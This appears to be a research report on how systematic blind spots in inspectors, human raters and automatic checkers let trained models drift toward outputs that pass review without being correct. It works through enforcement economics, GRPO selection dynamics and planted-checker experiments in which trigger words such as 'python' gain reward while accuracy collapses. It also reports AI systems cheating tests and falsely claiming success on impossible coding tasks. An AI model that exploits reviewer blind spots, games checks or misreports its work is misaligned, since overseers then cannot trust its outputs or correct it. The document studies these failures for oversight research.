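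Some errors that vary with the work do less harm to the incentive to comply. Polinsky and Shavell consider an inspector who measures how much care someone took, with some random error, and compares the result with a required standard. Misses are most common just below the standard, so the errors are systematic in the sense used here. But wrong rejections are common just above it, and people can avoid them by taking more care. Under fairly general conditions, people take more care than the standard requires. A miss rate that falls steadily as the work gets worse is therefore much less dangerous than one that stays at 100% for a whole kind of bad work.

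Repeated audits also catch most deficiencies missed at random, but not those in a blind spot. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who examines 8 of an organisation's 20 controls each year and detects 80% of the deficiencies in them. The chance of catching a particular deficiency is 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% in one audit and about 69% over three. The 69% figure assumes that each audit is an independent chance to catch the deficiency. If the auditor instead always detects the same 80% of deficiencies in the controls examined and never detects the rest, the average chance in one audit is still 32%. After ten audits, however, about 20% of deficiencies would remain undetected, compared with about 2% if the misses were random.

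The same problem arises in debate, a proposed method of supervising AI in which two systems argue opposing sides and a person judges the points that decide the argument. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from AISI, considers the assumption that people answer only a small share of questions wrongly. It notes that this share depends on where the questions come from. Trained debaters may steer arguments towards strange questions that people rarely encounter. If people are wrong about 1% of ordinary questions, almost all the questions in a debate could still fall within that 1%. Asking the same question repeatedly helps with random error, but systematic error requires asking different ones. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) makes a similar argument about AI systems that do research, predicting that optimisation will concentrate their mistakes where human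 reviewers are least likely to catch them.

### When reaching the blind spot costs something

An author may need time, skill or some sacrifice of quality to produce bad work of a kind that the inspector cannot see. Let c be this cost. A violation of kind k then pays when

g − c > (1 − mₖ − r)pf

In a complete blind spot mₖ is 1, so the condition becomes g > c − rpf. If the inspector never rejects good work, this reduces to g > c, and raising the inspection rate or the penalty has no effect. In the running example, an author who gains 1 will use a blind spot that costs 0.6 to reach, but not one that costs 1.2.

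Harsher penalties can even reduce compliance. With a 10% rate of wrong rejection, a compliant author expects to lose 0.2, so hiding is worthwhile at any cost below 1.2. Doubling the penalty to 40 doubles this loss and raises the limit to 1.4, so authors whose cost of hiding is between 1.2 and 1.4 switch from complying to hiding in the blind spot.

Stricter enforcement can also drive existing violations out of sight. Suppose again that the inspector never rejects good work. He catches every open violation he inspects but misses every hidden one, and hiding a violation reduces the author's gain by 0.6. At an inspection rate of 2%, an open violation has an expected penalty of 0.4 and leaves the author with 0.6. Hiding it would leave only 0.4, so authors violate openly. At 10%, the expected penalty for an open violation exceeds the gain, but hiding still leaves 0.4, so authors hide their violations.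 If 1,000 authors each submit one piece of work, the inspector finds about 20 violations at the lower rate and none at the higher one, even though all 1,000 authors are still violating and each now also loses 0.6 by hiding it. Similar reasoning applies to taxpayers with income that audits seldom uncover.

### Two inspectors with nothing to report

Ruth and Simon could each review the work of 1,000 such authors and report no violations. Ruth's authors comply, because an expected penalty of 1.4 outweighs the gain of 1. Simon's authors all skip the work that prevents timing bugs, and every change he inspects looks fine to him. The number of violations an inspector can expect to find is

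number of violations × inspection rate × (1 − miss rate)

The first term is zero for Ruth, and the last term is zero for Simon. Their records are identical and would remain so even if more changes were inspected.

Occasional wrong rejections would make Simon look better. If each reviewer rejected 5% of good changes, Ruth would inspect about 100 good changes and report about five violations, all of them false. Simon would report none, because he would see only changes with timing bugs, which he always passes. A manager who judged the work by reported violations would conclude that Simon's authors were more careful. The manager would need evidence from outside the reviewers' reports to tell the two situations apart.

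### What happens in a firm with many layers

The random-supervision guarantee assumes that observation reveals how much somebody worked. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026), a theoretical study of auditing, lists noisy and partial verification among the cases its guarantees don't yet cover. The analysis below is this report's own extension of the Calvo–Wellisz model, not a published result.

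Suppose that a supervisor who looks at someone's work randomly misses any slack with probability m, and that the firm then pays the full wage. If the chance of observation is p, the worker has a p(1 − m) chance of being paid only for the work done. Misses therefore multiply the model's detection function by 1 − m. The new function remains zero without supervision and still rises with the supervisor's time, so the proof that Mookherjee outlines applies, provided that an owner still earns more by hiring workers than by working alone.

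In the earlier example, workers earn 5, a full week's work brings in 10, and they work the full week if the chance of losing pay for slack is at least 20%. A perfect supervisor can maintain that chance for five workers. One who misses 20% of slack has to spend more time on each worker and can maintain it for only four.

| Random misses | People per supervisor | Profit with one supervising owner | Change in profit from each promotion |
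|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 25 | +15 |
| 20% | 4 | 20 | +10 |
| 40% | 3 | 15 | +5 |
| 60% | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| 80% | 1 | 5 | −5 |

As long as fewer than 60% of observations miss slacking, each new layer adds to profit and everyone works the full week, regardless of the number of layers. At 60%, supervision still makes people work, but expansion no longer raises profit, because an owner with two workers earns the same 10 as an owner working alone. Random rejections of good work would further reduce the number of people each supervisor can manage, and the firm might also have to raise wages to attract workers who expect to lose pay unfairly.

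A blind spot changes the worker's choice differently. Suppose supervisors can judge only one part of a job and always assume the other part has been done. Pay then depends only on the first part, while the burden of work depends on both. A worker who cares only about pay and burden will do none of the second part, whatever the wage and the chance of observation. If a supervisor watched all week, the worker would do the first part perfectly and still skip the second.

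If a tenth of every job is in the blind spot, each production worker brings in 9 instead of 10. Supervisors also skip a tenth of their supervision if their own superiors cannot see that it is missing, so each person below them has an 18% chance of being observed instead of 20%. In this example, 18% is still enough to make people complete the visible part of the job, because the job is lighter without the hidden part. The five-worker firm earns 45 − 25 = 20, and each promotion adds 11. Profit can still grow without limit, so Calvo and Wellisz's conclusion about the size of firms still holds. But a tenth of the work is left undone at every layer that shares the blind spot, and if that tenth is what makes the product safe or usable, the loss may be far greater than a tenth of revenue.

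Extra layers of review help only if they include someone who can see what the others miss. Ten reviewers with Simon's blind spot deter timing bugs no more than Simon does alone. A single reviewer who recognised every timing bug and checked a random 5% of all changes would restore an expected penalty of 0.05 × 20 = 1, which equals the author's gain.

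## Why a learner can find the blind spots of a fixed inspector

In the examples above, the authors know what a reviewer misses, and they compare the gain from a violation with the expected penalty. A learner doesn't need to do either. It produces outputs, the inspector accepts some, and training makes the accepted kinds more common. Under certain conditions, this process is enough to lead the learner to a blind spot.

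### Random error shrinks the signal

Suppose a good output deserves a reward of 1 and a bad output 0, and the inspector errs at random, with a wrong-acceptance rate m and a wrong-rejection rate r. A good output then earns 1 − r on average, and a bad one earns m. A way of answering that succeeds a share s of the time earns

s(1 − r) + (1 − s)m = m + J·s

Rad and colleagues use the same expression, written in terms of the share of bad outputs. The m term is the same for every way of answering, so it doesn't affect how they compare. If m is 30% and r is 10%, J is 0.6, and three ways of answering that succeed 90%, 50% and 10% of the time earn 0.84, 0.60 and 0.36. The gaps are 60% as large as under a perfect inspector, but the order is the same, as it is for any positive J.

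The same J shrinks the expected penalty in the economics of enforcement. There, a violator gains from the violation itself, so a small J can leave the penalty too weak to deter it. But if the verdicts are a learner's only source of reward, any positive J pushes it in the right direction, and a small J mostly slows its learning.

Rad and colleagues work this out for GRPO, a common training method that compares each answer's reward with its group's average and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, σ. If b is the share of bad outputs and η is the learning rate, then in the simplest case b changes at the rate

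db/dt = −η · (J/σ) · b²(1 − b)²

Only J can be negative, so b falls when J is positive, stays the same when J is zero and rises when J is negative. The speed isn't exactly proportional to J because of the division by σ. For example, when half the outputs are bad and the inspector wrongly accepts 30% of them, learning runs at about 73% of full speed, while exact proportionality would give 70%.

Random error can affect more than a learner's speed when developers use a KL penalty, as many do. This penalises the learner for moving away from the model it started as, and the learner settles where the penalty balances the reward. Rad and colleagues show that this balance point depends on J, so random error can leave the learner permanently worse as well as slower.

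A lower inspection rate doesn't change the order either. If developers train only on the outputs that somebody judged, fewer inspections mean less data, so chance matters more, but the verdicts still favor the same outputs on average. According to Rad and colleagues, the random variation in an update shrinks with the square root of the number of answers in the group, so a quarter as many answers would double it. If developers instead count every uninspected output as a pass, the gap between good and bad outputs becomes the inspection rate times J, which is smaller than J but has the same sign.

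### How a blind spot changes the order

Suppose that Simon, who misses only timing bugs, judges the programs of a learner who can write them in two ways. The careful way produces a working program 62% of the time and otherwise leaves an ordinary bug, which Simon catches. The shortcut leaves no ordinary bugs but always leaves a timing bug. Simon accepts 62% of the careful programs and all of the shortcut ones, so the shortcut gets more reward even though it never produces a working program.

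Suppose the shortcut starts as 1 program in 1,000. In a standard model of training that Rad and colleagues describe alongside their main one, each update multiplies a behaviour's share by e^(η × reward) and then rescales the shares so that they add up to 1. After n updates,

shortcut programs / careful programs = (1/999) · e^(0.38·η·n)

because 0.38 is the gap between their rewards. At a learning rate of 1, each update multiplies the ratio by about 1.46, and the shortcut draws level after ln(999)/0.38, or about 18 updates.

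| Updates | Programs that use the shortcut | Programs that Simon accepts | Programs that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 62.0% | 61.9% |
| 10 | 4.3% | 63.6% | 59.3% |
| 15 | 23.0% | 70.8% | 47.7% |
| 20 | 66.7% | 87.3% | 20.7% |
| 30 | 98.9% | 99.6% | 0.7% |

A manager who saw only Simon's verdicts would think that training had gone very well.

Ruth, who misses 30% of all bugs at random, would accept 73% of the careful programs and 30% of the shortcut ones, so the shortcut would shrink to about 1 program in 77,000 after ten updates. A harder task wouldn't reverse this, because a failed careful program is as likely to get past Ruth as a shortcut program. Clara, who misses 80% of timing bugs and about 9% of others, would accept 80% of the shortcut programs and 65% of the careful ones, so the shortcut would become as common as the careful way after about 47 updates. But if the careful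 way worked more than about 78% of the time, Clara would accept careful programs more often than shortcut ones, and the shortcut would die out. Simon accepts shortcut programs more often unless the careful way always works.

Training can also reinforce a bad program that Ruth lets through by luck. But if the learner produces it again, Ruth will probably reject it, and later verdicts undo the reinforcement. Simon makes the same mistake every time. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes noisy rewards from corrupted ones, which need not be right even on average. The paper adds that in ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns what a behaviour earns only by trying it. If the reward is always too high, trying it again produces the same wrong reward.

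The learner does not have to know that Simon or timing bugs exist. Dark moths became common on sooty trees because birds ate the pale ones, and no moth had to understand what birds can see. Rad and colleagues likewise compare GRPO to natural selection. Everitt and colleagues describe a system that was trained on a boat-racing game and scored highly by circling in a lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same targets, while losing every race. It found behavior that the score rewarded but its designers didn't want, and it didn't need to know what they wanted.

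The first thing Simon's example leaves out is that the learner might get better at the careful way. If it could learn to write only careful programs that work, these would earn 1, the same as the shortcut, and the shortcut would have no advantage. In the multiplicative model, the two would then keep their original ratio. In Rad and colleagues' analysis of GRPO, the most common of several equally rewarded behaviours eventually displaces the others, so a rare shortcut would disappear. By the same reasoning, the shortcut would displace right answers on a question so hard that the learner finds them less often than it finds the shortcut. Blind spots are therefore most dangerous when honest success is rare, or when the inspector also rejects a lot of good work.

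These models also treat each question separately. A correct answer is usually rewarded on only one question, while a shortcut may be rewarded on thousands, so what the learner picks up on easy questions may carry over to hard ones. This gives errors with a simple trigger a large advantage over scattered errors with no common trigger.

The figure of 18 updates is not a forecast either. In Rad and colleagues' equation for plain GRPO, a rare behaviour grows at a rate that depends on the square of its share, and the shortcut would need on the order of a thousand updates to catch up. Halfway through that time, it would make up only about 0.2% of programs, and someone who sampled a hundred programs would probably not see it.

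Finally, a fixed inspector like Simon never improves, so the shortcut has time to spread. If he learned to recognise timing bugs after 15 updates, when 23% of programs used the shortcut, it would earn no reward from then on and would fall back to 1 in 1,000 programs about nine updates later.

### A behaviour has to appear before training can favour it

A behaviour with a share of exactly zero stays at zero, because multiplying zero by anything gives zero. Rad and colleagues point out that if the starting model never produces a correct solution, training has nothing to amplify. Similarly, a learner can't find a blind spot unless it produces an output that falls in it at least once while the inspector is judging.

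For a behaviour that makes up a share x of outputs, the chance of at least one appearance in N outputs is

1 − (1 − x)ᴺ

In their training runs, Rad and colleagues sampled eight answers to each of 10,239 questions and went through the questions twice, which comes to about 164,000 answers. In a run of that size, a behaviour that starts in 1 in 1,000 answers would appear about 164 times even if it never became more common. One that starts in 1 in a million would have about a 15% chance of appearing at all. Longer training and more varied questions both make discovery more likely.

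A blind-spot answer that appears once may still teach the learner nothing, because if all eight answers to a question pass, none scores above the group's average. When the inspector accepts 62% of ordinary answers, the other seven all pass only 3.5% of the time, so a blind-spot answer nearly always scores above the average. When the inspector accepts 99%, the other seven all pass 93% of the time. This is another reason why a learner that already does well is less likely to drift.

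The zero rule also offers less protection than it seems to, because language models rarely give any output a probability of exactly zero. They also don't store each behaviour separately, so rewarding one output makes similar ones more likely. A learner that almost never produces a blind-spot output at first might approach it through a series of outputs that the inspector accepts slightly more often at each step.

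### Why accuracy on ordinary outputs is no guarantee

Before training, Simon judges 99.9% of the learner's programs correctly, because only 1 in 1,000 has a timing bug. After 20 updates he judges 33% correctly, and after 30 about 1%. His accuracy falls because more of the programs have timing bugs, not because he has become worse at reviewing.

The natural distribution is the mix of outputs an inspector ordinarily sees, and people usually measure accuracy on it. The induced distribution is the mix the learner produces once training has shaped its behavior. Questions also have natural and induced distributions, so trained debaters might steer an argument towards the few questions that people get wrong.

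A low error rate on the natural distribution limits the error rate on the induced distribution only if something limits how far training can move the learner. If the error rate starts at ε and no output becomes more than k times as common, the new error rate is at most kε. In Simon's case, the shortcut becomes 667 times as common in 20 updates, which raises the error rate from 0.1% to 67%.

A KL penalty can set such a limit. In the multiplicative model, a penalty of strength β has the same final effect as stopping after 1/β updates at a learning rate of 1. With β at 0.1, the shortcut settles at about 4% of programs, as in the table's row for 10 updates. With β at 0.05, it settles at about 67%. A strong penalty can therefore keep a learner out of a blind spot even if nobody knows where it is, but it limits honest improvement in the same way.

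Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can do very badly even when few of its observed rewards are wrong. In their model, an agent moves between states, each of which has a true reward between 0 and 1 and an observed reward that may be wrong. Regret is how much less true reward the agent gets than one that knew the true rewards from the start. Suppose there are 100 states and at most two have wrong observed rewards. In the worst case, the agent's average regret is 0.99 per step, close to the maximum of 1. The agent explores, finds the state with the highest observed reward and stays there. That state's true reward is 0.01, while the state that looked worst has a true reward of 1. The other 98 observed rewards are correct, but they don't affect where the agent ends up.

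Everitt and colleagues also considered an agent that knows some rewards may be wrong and tries to maximise the true reward. It can do just as badly, because nothing it observes shows which rewards are wrong. The problem is worse if any reward may be wrong in any way, because every world then has an opposite in which each true reward x becomes 1 − x and all the observations are the same. An agent that does well in one does badly in the other, and it can't tell which one it is in.

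These are worst cases, and the 100-state result also assumes that the agent can reach every state and stay there, which makes discovery certain. The result therefore doesn't show that a couple of errors would usually do so much damage, but it does rule out any general guarantee based on the number of errors alone.

If the observed reward is never wrong by more than ε for any output, the output with the highest observed reward is guaranteed to have a true reward within 2ε of the best. Everitt and colleagues call this limit on the error a natural assumption but point out that all of their examples violate it, since a corrupted state can have a high observed reward and a true reward of zero. A blind spot violates it too, because the inspector gives a reward of 1 to outputs that deserve 0.

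There is some evidence that real checkers' accuracy depends on whose work they judge. Gupta and Joshi found that almost all published error rates come from fixed sets of outputs. One study in their survey tested a checker that works without an answer key, and the share of wrong answers it rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the answers got stronger. But that study did not train a model against the checker, so it doesn't show that training causes the same decline.

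### If networks tolerate bad labels, why worry about bad ratings?

Experiments with mislabelled data seem to be evidence against this. In *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a dialogue by Zack M. Davis, an optimist called Simplicia argues with a pessimist called Doomimir. She says that a neural network can learn to recognise handwritten digits from data with twenty noisy labels for every correct one. She then asks why biased human ratings would cause a catastrophe instead of slightly worse performance. The scene ends before Doomimir answers.

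Simplicia's evidence is sound, and even understated. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one, and their network still recognised more than 90% of test digits. If the random labels are spread evenly, each of the ten digits gets ten of them, so the correct digit has 11 of the 101 labels and every other digit has 10. The correct label is still the most common, and a network with enough data can detect the difference.

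Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* that, with enough data, certain networks approach the best possible accuracy if the share of wrong labels is below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of categories. For ten digits, the limit is 90%, and the example above has about 89% wrong labels. For two categories, such as "accept" and "reject", the limit is 50%, which is also where J reaches zero. But the proof covers only symmetric noise, where every wrong label is equally likely.

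Eliezer Yudkowsky had already answered Simplicia's question in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. As quoted in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue between Eli Tyre and John Wentworth, he says that raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A system that learns to predict the ratings as accurately as possible therefore learns to predict the errors too.

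This is a real gap in Simplicia's argument, but systematic errors don't always mislead a network. Rolnick and colleagues found that networks could also learn the correct labels when the wrong ones favoured easily confused categories, although they needed more data. As Simplicia herself says, the correct label must be more common than any wrong one. A systematic error can break this condition for one kind of image. If people labelled every seven with a crossbar as a two, training on more data would only make the network classify crossed sevens as twos more consistently.

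Even then, if crossed sevens are 1% of the images, the network gets only about 1% of images wrong, because what it learns doesn't affect which images it receives. Simplicia's prediction of slightly worse performance is therefore right for a classifier, even when the errors are systematic. That prediction can fail when the inspector judges the learner's own outputs, because an error that affects 0.1% of outputs at the start of training may affect most of them by the end.

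Tyre describes this process as adverse selection. Raters who judge outputs during training discourage the misrepresentations they catch and reinforce the ones they miss. Tyre considers collecting all the ratings beforehand, but concludes that the learner would exploit the resulting reward model in the same way.

In the same dialogue, Wentworth argues that an approximate reward is fine if it is roughly right everywhere, which is close to the 2ε guarantee, and thinks the trouble comes from regions where ratings are wildly wrong. Tyre replies with a more everyday case. At 20, Tyre set out to read as many pages a day as possible and drifted towards lighter books. Page count isn't a wildly wrong way to rate light books, but they were easy to find and scored better. Simon's shortcut combines Wentworth's concern with Tyre's, since his verdict on it is completely wrong and the learner can reach it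 fairly easily.

Simplicia's argument is stronger when the error is known. She mentions a game-playing system that learned to run to the right-hand edge of each level, where the coin had always been, instead of learning to find the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of training games was enough to fix this. Doomimir asks whether she could have predicted that failure. Blind spots pose the same problem, because inspectors who knew what they were missing would already be looking for it.

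Yudkowsky concludes that perfectly learning and maximising human ratings would kill the people who gave them. This is a much stronger claim than the argument about selection. Selection pushes a learner towards blind-spot outputs, but how far it goes depends on how often it produces them to begin with, how well honest work is rewarded, how long training lasts and what constrains the learner. The harm depends on what those outputs do. A timing bug in a game and a hidden flaw in a power station's controls could be equally invisible to Simon. Simplicia is right that these are empirical questions, and experiments with digits can't answer them.

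### Whether mistakes gather where reviewers are not looking

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* applies the selection argument to AI systems that do safety research. It focuses on tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. It argues that training on human approval makes research look right to reviewers, so the mistakes that remain will resemble the ones reviewers miss, even if the systems aren't trying to sabotage anything.

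Part of this problem occurs in any reviewed work, including research by people. Suppose a batch of research contains 100 mistakes that reviewers can see and 10 that they can't. After the reviewers remove the 100, every remaining mistake is one they can't see, but there are still only 10. Training makes the problem worse only if it increases the number of mistakes that reviewers can't see.

Training can amplify a flaw that the inspector cannot see when the flaw makes the result look stronger, because the result then earns a higher rating. If the flaw does not change how the work looks, it earns nothing extra, and there is no particular reason for it to spread. The prediction that a learner will find the inspector's blind spots is therefore more convincing for mistakes that make the work look better than for mistakes in general.

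The paper's examples from current systems support only part of the argument. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. An inspector who missed either behaviour would have approved the work. People did notice these cases, though, and the paper describes many such errors as relatively easy to catch at present. The rates show that systems produce work that looks better than it is, but not that their mistakes have moved to where reviewers are weakest.

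Reviewers may also miss an AI system's mistakes for reasons unrelated to selection. The paper gives the example of a system that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model under test what the test is for. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, and a reviewer might not think to check for it. A flaw could fall in this blind spot even if the system was never trained against reviewers.

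To separate these explanations, researchers would have to count the mistakes that the same reviewers miss before and after training. But nobody has a reliable answer key for the research tasks that are the paper's main concern. Experimenters can avoid this problem by using tasks with known answers and introducing the inspector's errors themselves. Egashira and colleagues did this and found that training could slow down, stall or collapse, depending on the type of error.

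## Training experiments with planted errors

In these experiments, researchers replace the human inspector with an automatic checker because they can know its mistakes exactly. They start with a program that grades a task correctly, add a rule that makes it err in a chosen way, and train a model on its verdicts. They also keep the correct program so they can count the wrong verdicts during training, and they can repeat the run with a different error.

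These experiments can show whether a learner finds a given blind spot, how long that takes and what happens to its work, but not which blind spots people have or how complete those are. The checkers are also more rigid than most people. A human rater who saw the same odd word in every answer would probably become suspicious, while these programs keep accepting it.

### A checker that marks sums

Egashira and colleagues trained models to add and subtract decimals, in sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program generated new sums throughout, so the models could not succeed by memorising answers. The two main models were Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, with about 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, and neither had previously been trained to follow instructions. In each of 500 steps, the model wrote four answers to each of 64 sums, and training favoured answers that scored above the average for their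 sum. Both models began at about 20% correct and reached about 90% with a correct checker.

The planted errors included these:

- Random error: the checker reverses 20% or 50% of its verdicts on wrong answers, or the same share of its verdicts on right ones.
- Trigger words: it accepts any answer that contains "Certainly", or any that contains "python".
- Tolerance: it accepts wrong answers that are within 10%, or within 100%, of the right value.
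- Format: it rejects right answers that contain a common symbol for opening a displayed formula, or right answers that lack it.

After training, each model made 16 attempts at each of 500 new sums. The table gives the percentage of attempts that were correct.

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Random wrong acceptance, 20% | 84.0 | 89.7 |
| Random wrong acceptance, 50% | 82.2 | 87.4 |
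| Random wrong rejection, 20% | 85.3 | 89.2 |
| Random wrong rejection, 50% | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers with the symbol | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Rejects right answers without the symbol | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| Accepts answers within 10% | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts answers within 100% | 66.9 | 50.8 |
| Accepts "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| (Before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |

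Egashira and colleagues sort the outcomes into delay, plateau and collapse. In a delay, true accuracy lags behind the run with a correct checker but ends up close to it, as it did for Qwen under random error. In a plateau, accuracy rises and then gets stuck well short of what the model could reach, as with "Certainly" and the tolerance rules. In a collapse, accuracy falls, as it did under the "python" rule, which left both models far worse at arithmetic than before training.

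Repeating the main runs with three random seeds changed the scores somewhat but not the type of outcome. Two other training algorithms and a model with 32 billion parameters gave similar results.

Training plateaus because the checker stops distinguishing between answers. Under the tolerance rules, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer by about step 50. When all four answers to a sum pass, training doesn't favour any of them over the others.

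Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give a general condition for accuracy to fall while reward rises. They assume a fixed checker that never rejects good work. If p is the share of outputs that it accepts and q is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, true accuracy is p(1 − q). Training on the checker's verdicts pushes p up and puts no limit on q. Accuracy falls whenever

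p · (dq/dt) > (1 − q) · (dp/dt)

or, in words, whenever the shift towards wrong answers costs more than the rise in acceptance brings in. If Qwen's answers nearly all passed by the end of each run, q was about 36% with "Certainly" and over 99% with "python".

### Why one word did so much more damage

Both words guarantee a pass, so the difference must come from what the models do when they use them. A model using "Certainly" put the word at the start of its answer and then usually worked through the sum as before. A model using "python" wrote something that looked like a Python program, followed by a result it had invented without running any program. In one example, it gave about −33.05 for the sum above, when the right answer is 79.637.

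Egashira and colleagues measure this with what they call conditional advantage. For each answer y, they use the correct checker to calculate A\*(y), which is the answer's true reward minus the average for its question, divided by the standard deviation. The conditional advantage of a trigger t is the average of A\* over the set Sₜ of answers that contain it:

C(t) = (1/|Sₜ|) · Σ A\*(y), summed over y in Sₜ

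If one of four answers to a sum is right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right answer then has an advantage of about 1.73, and each wrong answer has one of about −0.58. A trigger that appears in the right answer and one wrong answer has a conditional advantage of about 0.58, while a trigger that appears only in wrong answers has one of about −0.58.

They then trained OLMo 51 more times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. All the phrases appeared in between 5% and 15% of the untrained model's answers. Four of the runs show the pattern:

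| Trigger phrase | Conditional advantage | Answers with the phrase before training | Share correct after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
| "add the first" | 0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |

The phrases "to the result" and "reason step by" were about equally common at the start. "To the result" is part of a normal way of doing a sum, but "reason step by" comes from the instructions, which the model learned to repeat over and over without giving an answer. "Let me verify" was just as strongly associated with bad answers, but it was half as common and did almost no harm.

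In another test, Egashira and colleagues cut the checker's tolerance interval in half, so that it accepted wrong answers only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. The new checker accepted strictly fewer wrong answers than the old one, yet training against it went worse, especially for OLMo. The checker's starting error rate could not have predicted this result. Training probably went worse because the full interval is centered on the right answer, while each half is centered on a wrong one.

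### Why a shared mistake is easier to learn

The simple selection model, in which each behaviour has its own share of outputs, doesn't explain the harmless "let me verify" run. Answers with that phrase always passed, so their share should have grown. But a language model uses the same parameters for all its answers. Similar wrong answers without the exact phrase still failed, and discouraging them may have discouraged the phrase too.

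In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied this effect of shared parameters in a model small enough to calculate the probability of every possible answer. The model learned 64 single-digit multiplications. For each, the checker accepted the right answer and one specific wrong answer. In some runs each question had its own wrong answer, and in others all 64 shared the same one. The checker's error rate, measured on a fixed list of answers, was the same in every case.

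Before training, about 13% of the answers that passed were wrong. When each question had its own accepted mistake, training reduced this to 2.5%, and true accuracy reached 97.4%. When all the questions shared the same accepted mistake, 16% of passing answers were wrong after training, and true accuracy reached only 84.0%. In the first case, a mistake that passes on one question fails on the other 63, and those failures make the model less likely to repeat it on any question. When Li and colleagues gave the model separate parameters for each question, it made almost no difference whether the questions shared an accepted mistake.

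The rise from 13% to 16% is less certain than the gap between the two conditions, because it depends heavily on one of ten runs and the median fell to 11%. At a learning rate three times as high, wrong answers increased in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. The more widely shared mistake led to worse results at every learning rate at which training worked at all. An inspector's odd lapse on one question is therefore much less dangerous than the same lapse on every question, even if the two were equally frequent in an audit.

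### Triggers that work only some of the time

Most of these planted blind spots are complete, meaning the trigger works every time. Egashira and colleagues came closest to random supervision by making the trigger work only with a certain probability. An answer containing "python" might pass automatically or get a correct verdict, and the model could not tell which. This is like sending a random share of such answers to a second inspector who doesn't have the blind spot.

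When the trigger worked 80% of the time, "python" still delayed training a lot but no longer caused a complete collapse. Qwen got worse at first, as it had with the full trigger, then began to recover after about step 100 and reached a middling score. When the trigger worked 50% of the time, the models did not exploit it, and training went almost as well as with a correct checker. The runs with "Certainly" and the tolerance rules also improved as the chance of a wrong acceptance fell.

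As with Clara, the hypothetical reviewer who misses 80% of timing bugs, the outcome depends on which kind of answer passes more often. "Python" answers are almost never correct, so they pass about as often as the trigger works. Both models started at about 20% correct, so even with the 50% trigger, "python" answers passed more often at first. But ordinary answers improved quickly and were passing more than 50% of the time before "python" had spread. On a task so hard that ordinary answers never passed more than 40% of the time, "python" would keep its advantage with the same trigger.

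Occasional correct verdicts can also let training recover. Suppose a model has come to use "python" in all four answers to a sum. If the trigger always works, all four pass and training has no difference in verdicts to learn from. If it works 80% of the time, the four verdicts differ for about 59% of sums. A right answer then always passes while the others sometimes fail, so training can begin to favour right answers again.

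Gupta and Joshi attribute the 50% result to the trigger's conditional advantage being too low. That can't be quite right, since conditional advantage depends only on the correct checker's verdicts, not on how often the trigger works. When the trigger works less often, the reward for using it falls.

### Blind spots that learners failed to reach

Even a trigger that always fools the checker is useless to a model that can't produce it. In one set of runs, Egashira and colleagues had the checker accept any wrong answer whose length fell within a certain range. This rule is simple to describe but was hard for the models to exploit. In most runs, the checker accepted less than 30% of wrong answers throughout, and the only effect was slower training. Wider ranges were easier to hit and sometimes raised that share to about 50%, as did a range around 300, roughly the length that answers reach under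 a correct checker anyway.

The "python" rule was just as harmless to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions. The model never wrote the word, so the rule never applied. But it did worse than the others under the tolerance rules. It could already produce nearly right answers, and rewarding those made its accuracy collapse at every tolerance except the tightest, 0.01%. Someone who tested the checker on only one model would have drawn the wrong conclusion about another.

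### The cost of random error

Random error did little harm to Qwen, but OLMo fell from 93.5% to 80.0% when the checker wrongly rejected half of its right answers. Egashira and colleagues say that random error delays learning but leaves final performance similar, which fits Qwen better than OLMo. At this error rate, four right answers to the same sum would not all get the same verdict 87.5% of the time, so late in training the model is mostly learning to prefer some right answers to others for no reason. Training for more than 500 steps might have closed the gap, but real developers also have fixed budgets.

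J does not determine how large the loss will be. OLMo scored 87.4% when the checker accepted half of the wrong answers and 80.0% when it rejected half of the right ones, although J was 0.5 in both cases. In the coding experiments by Rad and colleagues, wrong acceptances did more harm than wrong rejections. Gupta and Joshi report that at a J of 0.3, their model scored 14.6 when most errors were wrong acceptances and 16.0 when most were wrong rejections, compared with 20.8 with a clean checker.

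When a checker wrongly rejects right answers, a systematic error can even be better than a random one. OLMo scored 93.0% against the checker that rejected right answers containing the formula symbol, because it could stop using the symbol. In a more extreme test, the checker rejected every answer in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo filled its answers with repeated English words, which the language detector failed to recognize as English. Both then improved at arithmetic, although much later than usual. A learner can avoid wrong rejections that are predictable, just as it can seek out predictable wrong acceptances, but it picks up an odd, unwanted habit in the process.

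Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested random error in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* by training Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics problems and reversing the verdicts on a random share of the questions. For those questions, every wrong answer earned a reward and every right one earned nothing. With 40% of questions reversed, J is 0.2, but the model still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02% on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, compared with 75.85% under correct verdicts. Training failed with 50% reversed, where J is zero.

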